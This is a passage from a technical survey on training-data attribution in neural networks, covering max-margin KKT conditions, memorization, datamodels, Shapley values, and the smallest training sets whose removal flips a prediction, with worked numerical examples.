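The first unit is initially active on P and B but not on Q. Training on P turns it away from Q, since P·Q = −4, while training on B turns it toward Q, since B·Q = 10. All the slopes are nearly equal at this stage, so B has the larger effect and the unit soon becomes active on Q as well. By symmetry, the second unit becomes active on P at the same moment. From then on, the three examples together push both units in the direction (1, 1).

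Without B, the first unit never becomes active on Q and the second never becomes active on P. Each unit's weight vector ends up pointing in the direction of its own example.

| Training set | Limit of f(x), rescaled | m for P and Q | m for B | Score at (1, 0) | Score at (1, −1) | ½‖θ‖² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, Q and B | max(0, x₁ + x₂) | 1 | 20 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| P and Q | 0.2 max(0, 2x₁ − x₂) + 0.2 max(0, 2x₂ − x₁) | 1 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.89 |

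In the first network, B is far from the margin and has multiplier zero. Yet retraining without it, from the same starting point, lowers the score at (1, 0) from 1 to 0.4 and raises the score at (1, −1) from 0 to 0.6. The third property of support vectors therefore fails. The fourth also fails, because P and Q are the only margin examples and training on them alone gives a different model.

The last column shows that the second network has a shorter parameter vector. It also gives B a score well above 1, so it would have been a better solution to the margin problem for all three examples. Including B in training led to a KKT point that isn't the global minimum, and B then dropped out of the sum. Lyu and Li point out that such cases are easy to construct, and that convergence to a KKT point is perhaps the most one can prove without further assumptions about the network.

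### Different examples, same parameters

Even if we never retrain, the multipliers may not be unique. We find them by writing θ as a weighted sum of the gradients at the margin examples. If those gradients are linearly independent, only one set of weights works. Otherwise, we can often shift weight from some examples to others without changing θ.

The gradients of margin examples are likely to be linearly dependent if many of the examples activate the same hidden units. If the units use the nonlinearity max(0, z) and the network has no constants, the gradient ∇f(x; θ) is a linear function of x across examples that activate the same units. With inputs of d numbers, any d + 1 such examples therefore have linearly dependent gradients, however many parameters the network has. Suppose two positive margin examples and their midpoint activate the same units. The midpoint is then on the margin too,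 and a multiplier of 1 on it has the same effect as a multiplier of ½ on each of the other two. We had the same kind of freedom in choosing multipliers for the corners of the square in a support vector machine.

Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025), in *No Prior, No Leakage*, study what happens if we may also use inputs from outside the training set. They prove that we can merge two inputs with the same label and activation pattern into one. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ have multipliers a₁ and a₂, the replacement is

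(a₁x₁ + a₂x₂)/(a₁ + a₂), with multiplier a₁ + a₂.

We can also split one input into two by moving away from it in opposite directions, provided the new inputs keep its activation pattern and predicted class. Both operations preserve the weighted sum for θ.

Refael and colleagues prove that, for two-layer networks whose training inputs don't span the whole input space, splitting can produce inputs arbitrarily far from the original ones. For example, if a corner pixel is black, with value 0, in every training image, then its weight into each hidden unit is zero, because the weights into each unit are a weighted sum of training images. We can then replace each image with two copies that have half its multiplier each, and set the corner pixel to 1,000 in one copy and −1,000 in the other. Every score and activation stays the same, and the two copies average to the original image. The new inputs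 therefore satisfy all the KKT conditions, and the ones that replace margin examples are also on the margin.

A positive multiplier therefore does not prove that the network trained on an input. We can use the conditions to check whether a set of examples could account for the parameters. For attribution, we have to know the training set already, and even then several weightings of it may account for the parameters equally well.

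### Weight decay and other optimizers

The theorem describes training without any penalty on the parameters. In practice people often use weight decay, which adds (λ/2)‖θ‖² to the loss. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that this gives a similar sum without any theorem about margins. At a point where the derivative of the whole objective is zero,

θ = −(1/λ) Σᵢ (∂ℓᵢ/∂f(xᵢ)) ∇f(xᵢ; θ),

where ℓᵢ is the loss on example i. (Their printed version lacks the minus sign.) This is the representer-point argument applied to all layers at once. It holds for any differentiable loss, whether or not the network fits the data, and if the network is homogeneous, Euler's identity again turns it into a sum for the prediction.

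With the logistic loss, the sum includes every training example. For f(x) = abx with the examples 1 and 2, solving the condition with λ = 0.1 gives ab = 2.4, and the example at 2 accounts for about 16% of every prediction. With λ = 0.01, ab is 4.6 and that example's share is 2%. Its share goes to zero as λ does, so the sum approaches a sparse one that includes only the example at 1.

If we used the hinge loss instead, examples with m above 1 would have weight exactly zero even with a finite penalty, at any point where the network is differentiable and the derivative of the objective is zero. This wouldn't restore the deletion guarantees, because the problem would still be non-convex.

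The choice of optimizer matters more. Gradient flow leads to a margin problem with the ordinary length ‖θ‖, but most large models train with other methods. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, show that the margin problem then has a different norm:

- For Adam, the norm is the largest absolute value of any parameter.
- For Muon, an optimizer for weight matrices, it is the largest spectral norm of any of the matrices, where a matrix's spectral norm is the most by which it can stretch a vector.

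As before, only examples on the margin can have nonzero multipliers, but the weighted sum of gradients now equals a derivative of half the squared norm. This derivative equals θ only when the norm is Euclidean.

A linear model f(x) = w·x with one positive example at (2, 1) shows how gradient descent and Adam differ. With gradient descent, the limit is w = (0.4, 0.2), which is 0.2 times the example. With Adam, it is w = (1/3, 1/3), which isn't a multiple of the example. The example's multiplier is 1/9 in the Adam case, so the weighted sum is (2/9, 1/9), which doesn't equal w. We therefore can't reconstruct Adam's w, or its prediction for a query such as (0, 1), by adding up contributions of the form multiplier times label times kernel.

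These results assume that the direction of the parameters converges, that the step size shrinks over time, and that the network is smooth, which excludes networks that use max(0, z). But in experiments on 2,048 handwritten digits, Gronich and Vardi found the same pattern with max(0, z) as with its square. Plain gradient descent reached the largest margin in the ordinary norm, and Muon reached the largest in the spectral norm. Adam and a simpler method that uses only the signs of an averaged gradient did best in the largest-parameter norm.

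Jacobs and Montúfar find the same kind of dependence for mirror flow, a family of training methods that replaces the ordinary geometry of parameter space with another (*Implicit Bias of Mirror Flow in Homogeneous Neural Networks*, 2026). They report that the resulting margin problem still has the form of a support vector machine, but without an ordinary kernel, which is an inner product of features.

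### Network support vectors

In *Sample Compression, Support Vectors, and Generalization in Deep Learning* (2018), Snyder and Vishwanath fit a support vector machine to a trained network and count the support vectors.

Their features come from paths. A path starts at one input number and passes through one hidden unit in every layer. With the nonlinearity max(0, z) and no constants, a network's output is a sum over paths of

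(product of the weights along the path) × (the input number, if every unit on the path is active, and otherwise 0).

The second factor is the path feature, which the parameters affect only by determining which units are active. The inner product of two inputs' path features is the inner product of the inputs themselves times the number of ways to pick one unit from each hidden layer that is active for both inputs. If two images share 8, 5 and 4 active units in three hidden layers, that number is 8 × 5 × 4 = 160.

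Snyder and Vishwanath then assume that the products of weights form the maximum-margin classifier for these features. They don't prove this, and Lyu and Li's theorem doesn't imply it, because the theorem concerns the length of the parameter vector, not the length of the vector of products. The two can lead to different classifiers, as in the two-path network f(x) = u₁v₁x₁ + u₂v₂x₂. With one positive training example at (2, 1), the shortest parameter vector that gives m = 1 has path products (0.5, 0), while a support vector machine on the path features returns (0.4, 0.2).

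The assumption seems to be a fair approximation on real images. Snyder and Vishwanath trained convolutional networks to tell frogs from ships in CIFAR-10, froze the path features, and fit a support vector machine to them. The support vector machine and the network agreed on about 99% of the validation images.

They call the machine's support vectors network support vectors. For handwritten digits in two classes, 0–4 and 5–9, these typically made up about 15% of the training set, and the fraction fell toward 10% as the training set grew. With random labels it was about 60%. Their explanation is that the network still learns the natural division of the digits, which takes about 10% of the images as support vectors, and then has to store as exceptions the roughly 50% of images whose random labels contradict that division. The fraction also rose with wider layers and fell as layers were added,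 dropping by more than half from three hidden layers to six.

These percentages are too high if some multipliers reached their ceiling, C. Snyder and Vishwanath used a soft-margin machine with C = 0.00001 and argue that C makes no difference if a boundary separates the classes. That isn't true in general, since C = 0.1 turned all four examples into support vectors in the four-point machine. However, they report consistent results with other values of C, and the kernel values in such networks can be large enough to keep the multipliers very small.

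The network support vectors don't determine the network either. Refitting the machine on them gives the same machine, but only because the path features stay fixed. Snyder and Vishwanath prove that at most 2^(s + ns + n) classifiers can satisfy their assumption with support vectors from a given set, where s is the number of examples in the set and n is the number of hidden units. Their standard digit network has 48 hidden units and is trained on 20,000 images. With 15% of the images as support vectors, the exponent is 147,048. They use this finite limit on the number of classifiers to bound the error on new data, as in sample compression.

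### Deep Support Vectors

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Support Vectors*, apply the idea to standard image classifiers, including networks with skip connections, which the theorem excludes. They look for inputs and weights that satisfy what they call the DeepKKT conditions:

- The network classifies each input correctly.
- Each weight λᵢ is nonnegative.
- The parameters equal −Σᵢ λᵢ∇ℓᵢ, a weighted sum of loss gradients.
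- Each input lies on the data manifold, which roughly means that it looks like a natural image.

They leave out one condition, complementary slackness, because it would take a lot of computation and they consider it hard to define for a deep network. They argue that their method satisfies it implicitly, since the network's predictions for the candidate inputs become less certain during the search. That is weak evidence, and the omission matters because complementary slackness is the condition that limits the sum to margin examples.

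We can see the effect in f(x) = abx. At a = b = 3, the example at 1 satisfies the first three conditions by itself with λ = 8,104. The example at 2 isn't on the margin, but it also satisfies them by itself, with λ of about 33 million. It needs a larger λ because its loss gradient is so small. In a sum of loss gradients, λ times the slope of the loss corresponds to a support vector machine's multiplier, so a large λ can simply mean that the network is confident about the example.

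Lee and colleagues nevertheless found λ useful. On CIFAR-10, networks trained only on the images with the highest λ in each class had higher test accuracy than networks trained on randomly chosen images. When Lee and colleagues fitted weights to test images instead, the total weight of a class correlated strongly with the network's accuracy on that class. This also confirms that an input can get a weight without being in the training set.

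In most of their experiments, Lee and colleagues generate new images that satisfy the conditions. A network trained from scratch on 50 such images per class, generated without access to the original data, reached 39% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. When the generation started from real training images, accuracy was 54%. That is a good result for so few images, and better than the other methods they tested with the same access to data. But a support vector machine trained only on its support vectors loses no accuracy. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they describe the equivalence with support vectors intuitively and have not proved it.

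## Removing examples and retraining

The weighted sums described so far start from a trained network or its training run, and none of them reliably predicts what happens if we delete an example and train again. We can instead say that a prediction depends on an example if removing the example and retraining changes the prediction. This definition works for any learning method and needs no kernel or gradient. The change is hard to measure, though, because retraining takes a lot of computation and its result is partly random.

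### Removal effects and memorization

Write f(x; S) for the output at a query x after training on the set S. This output varies from run to run, so the removal effect of example i is a difference between two averages over training runs:

E[f(x; S)] − E[f(x; S without i)].

The output can be a score, a loss, or a value that is 1 if the network classifies the query correctly and 0 if not. With the 1-or-0 output, the removal effect is the change in the probability of a correct answer.

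The query can be the training example itself. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, call this self-effect memorization, following an earlier paper by Feldman:

mem(i) = P(correct on example i after training on S) − P(correct on example i after training on S without i).

If a network always classifies a blurry photograph correctly after training on it, but only 5% of the time without training on it, the photograph's memorization is 0.95. A typical photograph that the network would classify correctly without training on it has memorization near 0. In the four-point support vector machine, the example at −1 has memorization 1 because the machine misclassifies it when we leave it out. The examples at −4 and 3 have memorization 0.

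The average of mem(i) over the training set is the training accuracy minus the leave-one-out accuracy. A network that fits every training image but gets only 72% of new images right therefore has an average memorization of about 0.28. This gap is a measure of overfitting, and we can use memorization scores to identify the particular examples that contribute to it.

Averaging over runs takes a lot of compute. Suppose a query's score varies between runs with a standard deviation of 1, and removing an example lowers it by 0.01 on average. Measuring this effect with a standard error of 0.005 takes 80,000 runs with the example and 80,000 without it. Fewer runs are enough for larger effects, but Feldman and Zhang calculate that estimating the memorization of 50,000 examples one at a time, each to within about 0.1, would still take millions of runs.

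### The learning algorithm and the individual network

Averages describe the learning algorithm, but people often want to know about one network, such as one that has just made a mistake. *MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) distinguishes how a newly trained network would behave on average without the example from how this particular network would have behaved without it, given the same initial parameters and data order.

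For the average question, let g be a method's prediction of the output after training on some set S′. Its expected squared error splits into two parts:

E[(g − f(x; S′))²] = (g − E[f(x; S′)])² + E[(f(x; S′) − E[f(x; S′)])²].

The first part is the reducible error, which a better method could bring to zero. The second is the irreducible error, the variance between runs on the same data. No method that uses only the training set can reduce it.

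In the linear model we trained earlier on A = (1, 0) and B = (1, 1), deleting B lowered the score at (0, 1) by 1/3, 0, 1/2 or 0, depending on the run. If the four runs are equally likely, the average removal effect is 0.21. Without B, the four scores are 0, 0, 0 and 2, so the prediction of the retrained score with the lowest expected squared error is 0.5, and that error is 0.75. If we know which run produced our model, we can predict the retrained score exactly.

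To study an individual network, Ilyas and Engstrom fix the random seed, keep every batch the same, and multiply the deleted example's loss by zero. The training set then fully determines the output, so the irreducible error is zero. Predicting the output can still be hard, because a tiny change early in training may have large and erratic effects later. They built MAGIC, which uses derivatives through the training run, to predict how a deletion changes a single model. Averaging its predictions over many seeds would also give the average effect.

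The distinction doesn't arise for a support vector machine with a unique solution. For networks, we could also ask how the whole set of possible solutions moves when the data changes. *Set-Valued Sensitivity Analysis of Deep Neural Networks* (Wang, Wang and Ban, 2024) does this for small changes to the training inputs. It proves that, under certain conditions, the nearby solutions for a layer of a fully connected network move by at most a constant times the change in the data. Deleting an example is a larger change than the theorem covers.

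### Random subsets

Feldman and Zhang avoid retraining separately for each example by using the same networks for all of them. They draw many random subsets, each containing 70% of the training set, and train one network on each. For any training example and any query, they then compute

(share of correct answers among networks trained with the example) − (share among networks trained without it).

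They trained 2,000 networks for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and 4,000 each for handwritten digits and CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. With 4,000 networks, about 2,800 train on any given image and about 1,200 do not. Their error bound guarantees a standard error of at most about 0.035 for every pair of a training image and a query. They call the estimated quantity influence, although it is a difference and not a derivative. It measures the effect of adding an example to a random 70% of the data, which can differ from the effect of removing it from the full set.

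About 32% of ImageNet's training images had a high memorization score (at least 0.3). Removing them all lowered test accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by 2.6. The highest-scoring images were a mixture of mislabeled, ambiguous, and unusual but correctly labeled images. Feldman argues that networks memorize such images because natural data have a long tail of rare types, and a network that sees one example of a rare type must memorize it to recognize the next one.

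To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for memorized training images that raised accuracy on a test image of the same class by at least 0.15. They found 1,015 such pairs on CIFAR-100 and 1,641 on ImageNet. Most of the affected test images had only one such training image (774 of 888 on CIFAR-100 and 1,298 of 1,462 on ImageNet). When they removed all the training images in the CIFAR-100 pairs, accuracy on the 888 test images fell from 72% to 45%. This drop accounted for nearly all the accuracy lost on the full test set. The result is good evidence for the long-tail explanation, although effects above 0.4 almost always came from near-duplicates or photographs taken together.

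They also tried a shortcut similar to the last-layer methods. They trained one network on all of CIFAR-100, froze its features, and retrained only the last layer on each subset. This was 720 times faster, but it found only 38 images with memorization above 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they retrained the whole network. The frozen features had already been trained on the images left out of each subset.

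### Datamodels

A datamodel is a simple function that predicts a network's output on one query from the list of examples in its training set. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, construct one as follows:

1. Draw many random subsets containing a fraction α of the training set.
2. Train a network on each and record its output on the query. They use the correct-class margin, which is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.
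3. Fit a linear function θ₀ + Σ θᵢ, where the sum runs over the examples in the subset, by minimizing the average squared error plus λ Σᵢ |θᵢ|.

The function depends only on which examples are present, not on what they contain. The lasso penalty in the last step sets many weights to exactly zero. Ilyas and colleagues choose λ separately for each query by testing the fit on held-out networks.

"Datamodels: Predicting Predictions from Training Data" used 300,000 networks for CIFAR-10, each trained on half of the training set. At 17 seconds per network on one GPU, training them takes about 59 days of GPU time, but the same networks can be used for every query. The paper used 1.5 million networks for subsets of 10%. It also reports datamodels for a set of satellite images.

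The datamodels predicted the average outputs of networks trained on new random subsets with a correlation above 0.99. The correlation is this high partly because it is computed over all the queries together, and much of the variation among them is between easy and hard images. The outputs are also averaged over 100 networks per subset, which removes most of the chance variation.

A separate comparison takes the queries one at a time and measures the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs:

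| Estimator | Networks | Output | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 25,000 | Correct or not | 0.028 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Correct or not | 0.053 |
| Difference of averages | 100,000 | Correct-class margin | 0.213 |
| Lasso regression | 100,000 | Correct-class margin | 0.320 |

The difference of averages is Feldman and Zhang's estimator. Ilyas and colleagues prove that, with half-size subsets and enough networks, it gives the same estimates as ordinary linear regression, up to a constant factor. The presence of one example is almost uncorrelated with the presence of another, so adjusting for the other examples barely changes the estimate. The improvement from the first row to the last comes from more networks, a more informative output and the penalty.

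Ilyas and colleagues also tested larger and less random deletions. They removed between 10 and 1,280 CIFAR-10 images chosen for a particular query, retrained 20 networks without them, and compared the fall in the output with the sum of the removed images' weights. The rank correlation over all queries and group sizes was 0.98 for CIFAR-10 and 0.94 for the satellite images, so the weights are accurate enough to guide a search for small sets whose removal flips a prediction.

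One of their tests comes close to testing the third property of support vectors, that deleting a zero-weight example changes nothing. They removed up to 2,560 randomly chosen images with zero weight, about 5% of the training set, and the effect on the query was negligible. In a support vector machine, the property holds for any set of zero-weight examples. A random selection is an easy test because, if a query depends on a group of interchangeable images, the selection will rarely contain the whole group.

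### Duplicates and Shapley values

Interchangeable examples are a problem for any definition based on removing one example at a time. Suppose we add a second copy of the example at 1 to the four-point training set. If we delete either copy, the boundary doesn't move, and the score at input 0.5 stays at 0.5. If we delete both, the score falls by 0.75. Each copy therefore has a removal effect of zero, even though the prediction depends on the pair. The multipliers don't determine each copy's influence either, because any split of their total of 0.5 between the copies gives the same machine.

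The Shapley value, which comes from cooperative game theory, divides credit for the output among the training examples. An example's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that example is added to the training set, taken over all orders in which the examples could be added one at a time. In any order, the changes add up to the difference between the output with all examples and the output with none, so the Shapley values do too. Ghorbani and Zou introduced the method for training examples in 2019 as data Shapley.

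If we keep the other three examples in the training set and add the copies in random order, only the first copy added changes the score. Each of the c copies is first with probability 1/c, so each gets 0.75/c. The next table compares this value with the average effect of adding a copy to a random subset that contains each of the other copies with probability α.

| Copies of the example at 1 | Effect of deleting one copy | Average effect, α = 70% | α = 50% | α = 10% | Shapley value |
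|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.375 | 0.675 | 0.375 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00001 | 0.0015 | 0.29 | 0.075 |

Retraining on random subsets reveals the effect of a duplicated example only if the subsets often leave out all its other copies. With ten copies, a subset of half the data almost always contains another one, so the estimated effect of each copy is close to zero. With subsets of 10%, the estimated effect of each copy is 0.29, and the ten estimates add up to 2.9, far more than the 0.75 lost by removing all ten copies. Only the Shapley values add up to 0.75.

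Ilyas and colleagues describe the same dependence on α for real images. If the training set has many pictures of planes against a blue sky, no single one has much effect on a model trained on a large subset, so a datamodel for a similar query may give all of them very little weight. For some CIFAR-10 queries, datamodels from 10% subsets gave their largest weights to near-duplicates that datamodels from 50% subsets missed. Large subsets work better for an unusual query that depends on a handful of images. A datamodel's weights therefore describe training sets of a certain size, and perhaps no single size suits every query.

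The Shapley value avoids this choice by giving equal weight to every size, including training sets of a few examples, where almost any example matters. In the four-point machine, suppose we keep the two negative examples, add the positive ones at 1 and 3 in random order, and set the score at 0.5 to −1 when neither is present. The example at 3 raises the score by 0.75 if it comes first and by 0 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.375. Yet its multiplier is zero, so deleting it from the full training set changes nothing. The Shapley value is reasonable if we want to give an example credit for being a good substitute, but misleading if we want to know what deleting it would do.

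Exact Shapley values require the output for every possible subset, and even estimates from random orders usually need thousands of networks.

### When effects add up

A linear datamodel assumes that the effect of removing a group of training examples is the sum of its members' effects. Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis*, show that this assumption can hold for one choice of model output and fail for another. In their example, a correct answer depends on how many of a group of related training images are present. With ten such images, the log-odds of the correct class might be −5 when none are present and rise by 1 with each image, reaching 5 when all are present.

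Removing one image lowers the log-odds from 5 to 4 and the probability from 99.3% to 98.2%, a loss of 1.1 points. Removing all ten lowers the probability to 0.7%, a loss of almost 99 points, although the ten single effects add up to only 11. On the log-odds scale, the single effects add up exactly to the effect of removing all ten. The correct-class margin behaves much like log-odds, which may explain why Ilyas and colleagues found such additive effects. Using the margin instead of the probability doesn't solve the problem of redundancy, though. In the example with two copies, the output was a score, not a probability, and the single effects still added up to zero.

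Saunshi and colleagues also devised a way to estimate how well the best linear datamodel could fit without training enough networks to find it. For almost half of 1,000 test images, the part of the output that no linear function could explain was less than 10% of the average squared output. That average includes the square of the mean output, so the unexplained share can be small even if a linear function explains none of the variation. For an image with a mean output of 10 and a variance of 4, it is always below 4%. This probably explains part of their finding that the fit is best when networks are confidently right or wrong.

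### The linear datamodeling score

We can use the same assumption to test any attribution method, whether or not it involves retraining. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines a measure for this called the linear datamodeling score. To compute it, we draw random training subsets of equal size and train a network on each. For each subset, we add up the scores that the method gives to its members and use the sum to predict the network's output on a query. The linear datamodeling score is the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs over all subsets, averaged over queries.

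For instance, suppose a method gives examples A, B, C and D scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1. It then predicts 3, 2, 0 and −1 for the subsets AB, AC, BD and CD. If the networks' outputs are 1.9, 1.2, 1.4 and 0.3, the method has the middle two in the wrong order, so the rank correlation is 0.8. A perfect order would give 1, and random scores would give about 0.

Park and colleagues find that 100 to 500 networks are enough to estimate the score, many fewer than a datamodel needs. They describe datamodels as a kind of oracle for this test because the regression directly fits the outputs that the test measures.

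The linear datamodeling score depends only on ranks, so a method could overstate every effect a hundredfold and still score 1. If the model is trained only once on each subset, chance variation keeps even a perfect method below 1. Random subsets also rarely remove a whole group of duplicates. If an example appears ten times and each subset contains half the training data, only about one subset in 1,000 lacks all ten copies, so a method that assigns zero influence to every copy would score almost as high as one that doesn't.

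### How many examples matter

The weights of a datamodel are mostly zero, which resembles the second property of support vectors. But the penalty in the regression produces zeros whether or not the true effects are zero. Saunshi and colleagues worked out exactly how. With half-size subsets and unlimited networks, an example with an average effect of e gets the weight

- e − 2λ if e is above 2λ,
- e + 2λ if e is below −2λ,
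- 0 otherwise.

Without the penalty, the weight would equal e. The penalty shifts every weight toward zero by the same amount and sets those that would cross zero to zero. For CIFAR-10 test images, Ilyas and colleagues tried values of λ up to 0.01, which corresponds to a cutoff of 0.02. If 1,000 training images each had an effect of 0.01, a datamodel with that cutoff would give all of them zero weight, even though together they would raise the output by 10.

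The penalty still improves predictions. Ilyas and colleagues found that regression without the penalty on 300,000 networks predicted new outputs worse than regression with the best penalty on only 10,000. Each unpenalized weight has a small random error, and 50,000 such errors add up. The penalty therefore removes more noise than signal, so most of the weights must be too small to measure well, though they need not be zero.

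The count also depends on the subset size. Datamodels from larger subsets seem to have had fewer nonzero weights, as we would expect if large subsets hide the effects of interchangeable images.

Some of the concentration is real. Feldman and Zhang used no penalty in their estimates and still found over a thousand ImageNet test images for which a single training image made a large difference. These were only 2.9% of the test set, however, and with a cutoff of 0.15, we can't tell whether the other predictions depend on hundreds of training images or on tens of thousands.

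### STRIDE

Training thousands of large language models is infeasible. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues, 2026) still measures the effects of subsets of training examples, but replaces retraining with small changes to the output of one trained model. These changes depend on the model's activations, the numbers its layers compute from an input.

They assign each training example to several random subsets, and for each subset k they learn a "steering operator" that shifts the model's output scores:

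new scores = o(x) + B(h(x))·Aₖ.

Here o(x) is the original list of scores, h(x) is the list of activations at a chosen layer, B is a small network that all subsets share, and Aₖ is a matrix for subset k. The language model stays frozen. Each operator is trained to improve the model's predictions on its own subset, leave predictions on other examples nearly unchanged, and have effects that add up over examples.

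For a new query, Dagli and colleagues apply each operator in turn and record how much it lowers the loss, which gives one measurement per subset. They then fit one score per training example, again with a lasso penalty, so that the sum of the scores in each subset matches that subset's measurement.

STRIDE obtained linear datamodeling scores between 0.16 and 0.18 on language models trained with 286 million to 1.38 billion parameters. The best competing method, AirRep by Sun and colleagues, learns text representations for attribution. It scored between 0.14 and 0.16 on the three smaller models and was too slow to finish on the largest, where STRIDE took 9.9 hours. On models fine-tuned to follow instructions, STRIDE scored from 0.16 to 0.40, better than AirRep on two datasets and worse on two. These results are useful for methods that need so little computation, but a rank correlation of 0.17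 leaves most of the variation between retrained models unexplained.

The procedure Dagli and colleagues set out also uses no retrained models, although their introduction describes the operators as fitted to the responses of retrained models. An operator learns to do better on a subset that the frozen model has already trained on, which resembles a little extra training on that subset. Only tests such as the linear datamodeling score can show whether it also predicts the effect of leaving the subset out.

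STRIDE relies on sparsity much more heavily than datamodels do. In the largest application, Dagli and colleagues had about 11.4 million training examples and only 1,000 subsets, so infinitely many sets of scores fit the measurements. A theorem from compressive sensing, the theory of recovering sparse signals from few measurements, guarantees the correct scores if only a few examples matter and the subsets overlap in a suitable way. For 50 relevant examples, this requires on the order of 600 subsets. The guarantee does not apply if a prediction depends a little on each of 100,000 examples.

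Dagli and colleagues report that influence was concentrated in a small fraction of the training examples in several datasets. STRIDE's short lists are not further evidence of this concentration, because a lasso fit to 1,000 measurements always has a solution with at most 1,000 nonzero scores, however many examples the prediction depends on.

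## Smallest sets of examples that change or preserve a prediction

Removal effects and datamodel weights score training examples one at a time. To find out whether a few examples together account for a prediction, we have to look at sets. A flipping set is a set of training examples whose removal changes a query's predicted class after retraining. A sufficient set gives the same result as the full training set when we train on it alone, meaning either the same class for one query or the same model for all queries.

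In the four-point support vector machine, with negative examples at −4 and −1 and positive examples at 1 and 3, the smallest flipping set for the query 0.5 is {1}, because deleting the example at 1 makes the score negative and no other single deletion does. By the fourth property, the support vectors {−1, 1} are sufficient to reproduce the whole model.

Preserving a single prediction is much easier. Training on {−4, 3} gives f(x) = (2x + 1)/7, which is also positive at 0.5, although neither example is a support vector. But if we put −1 back, the boundary moves to 1 and the prediction at 0.5 becomes negative. If we train on {−1, 1} instead, putting back the other examples changes nothing.

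A flipping set for a support vector machine must contain at least one support vector, but it can contain other examples too. For the query 2, deleting the example at 1 only moves the boundary to 1, so the prediction stays positive. The smallest flipping set is {1, 3}, because deleting both leaves no positive examples, and the machine then classifies every input as negative.

### Why the top-scoring examples can be the wrong set

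As we saw, duplicates can each have a removal effect of zero even though the prediction depends on them jointly. Redundancy can also make removal effects misleading when none of them is zero. Suppose we fit y = wx by least squares to A = (1, 2.8), D = (1, −3.2) and two identical examples B and C at (2, 2.1). The predicted class of any positive query is the sign of w.

| Removed | w | Fall in w | Fall predicted from derivatives |
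|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.8 | – | – |
| A | 0.58 | 0.22 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.1 |
| A and B | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B and C | −0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 |

A has the largest effect on its own, but the smallest flipping set is {B, C}. For a regression with one coefficient, the fall in w after removing a set S is exactly

(sum of xᵢrᵢ over S) / (sum of xᵢ² over the remaining examples),

where rᵢ = yᵢ − wxᵢ is the error of the full fit on example i. The numerator is additive, but the denominator shrinks with every removal. B and C supply 8 of its 10 units, so without them the fit is easy to move.

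Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) call this amplification in *Most Influential Subset Selection*. They prove that removing all c copies of an example has c(1 − h)/(1 − ch) times the effect of removing one copy, where h is the example's leverage, or how strongly the fitted value at its input depends on its own label. For B and C, h is 0.4 and the factor is 6. Removing two examples can also have less effect than removing just one of them, even when each has a positive effect on its own.

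One improvement is to remove the top example, refit, recompute all the effects, and repeat. In Hu and colleagues' experiments with linear regression, logistic regression and a small neural network, this adaptive search chose more influential sets than a single ranking did at every set size they tried. But it can't undo an early mistake. In the table's example, it removes A first and needs three removals to flip the sign.

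*Finding Most Influential Sets* (Konrad and Kuschnig, 2026) solves the one-coefficient case exactly. The method starts with a guess η for the largest possible fall, selects the k examples with the highest values of xᵢrᵢ + ηxᵢ², and uses the fall from removing them as the next guess. With k = 2 and a first guess of η = 0, the first selection is A and one of the copies, which gives η = 0.6. The second is B and C, which gives η = 1, and the selection no longer changes. Trying every set of 10 out of 100 examples instead would take about 200 days at a microsecond per set. A neural network has no such formula for the effect of removing examples, so searches for sets that flip its predictions remain approximate.

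### Dropping a little data from a study

The usual approximation comes from work on the reliability of economic research. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, ask whether a study's conclusion would survive the loss of a small fraction of its data. They give each observation i a weight sᵢ, which is 1 if we keep it and 0 if we drop it, and approximate the estimate φ by

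φ(s) ≈ φ(all weights 1) + Σᵢ (sᵢ − 1)ψᵢ,

where ψᵢ is the derivative of φ with respect to sᵢ at full weight. Dropping a set then lowers the estimate by the sum of its ψᵢ, so the best set of a given size consists of the observations with the largest ψᵢ. One further analysis without those observations checks the result.

The main example Broderick and colleagues use is a study of a lottery for public health insurance in Oregon, which found positive effects on seven measures of health. For each measure, under each of two methods of analysis, they looked for observations whose removal would reverse the sign of the effect, make it statistically insignificant, or make it significant in the opposite direction. Refitting without those observations confirmed 40 of the 42 predicted changes, including all 14 sign reversals, which required removing between 0.3% and 1.2% of the sample. In a study of small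 loans in Mexico, removing one of 16,500 observations reversed the sign of the average effect on household profit.

A very precise estimate can depend on 1% of the data even if no observation is an outlier and the model is correct. Let σ/√N be the standard error of an estimate from N observations. If the derivatives follow a bell curve, dropping the worst 1% of the data moves the estimate by about 0.027σ, however large N is. With 22,000 observations, a 95% confidence interval extends only 0.013σ to each side, so this change moves the estimate outside the interval.

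The approximation is least reliable when a change requires removing much of the data. In the regression with A, B, C and D, the positive derivatives add up to only 0.4, so the additive method finds no set whose removal would make w negative. Removing B and C, which are half the data, does make it negative. When the method finds no set, Broderick and colleagues recommend concluding only that no small fraction of the data is enough.

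*Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024) constructs examples in which both additive and adaptive methods miss influential sets. The paper concentrates on these misses because refitting the model once without a proposed set exposes a false alarm, but no single refit can rule out a set that the search overlooked. Similarly, retraining a classifier can confirm that removing a set flips a prediction, but not that the set is the smallest one that does so.

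### Flipping a classifier's prediction

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, apply the additive approximation to individual predictions. They sort the training examples by estimated effect on the query's predicted probability and add them to a set until the estimated probability crosses the classification threshold. A second version then estimates the parameters without that set, recomputes the effects, and looks for a smaller set within it that would also flip the prediction. The second version's sets were considerably smaller on average, for example 151 movie reviews instead of 247 when the inputs were word counts.

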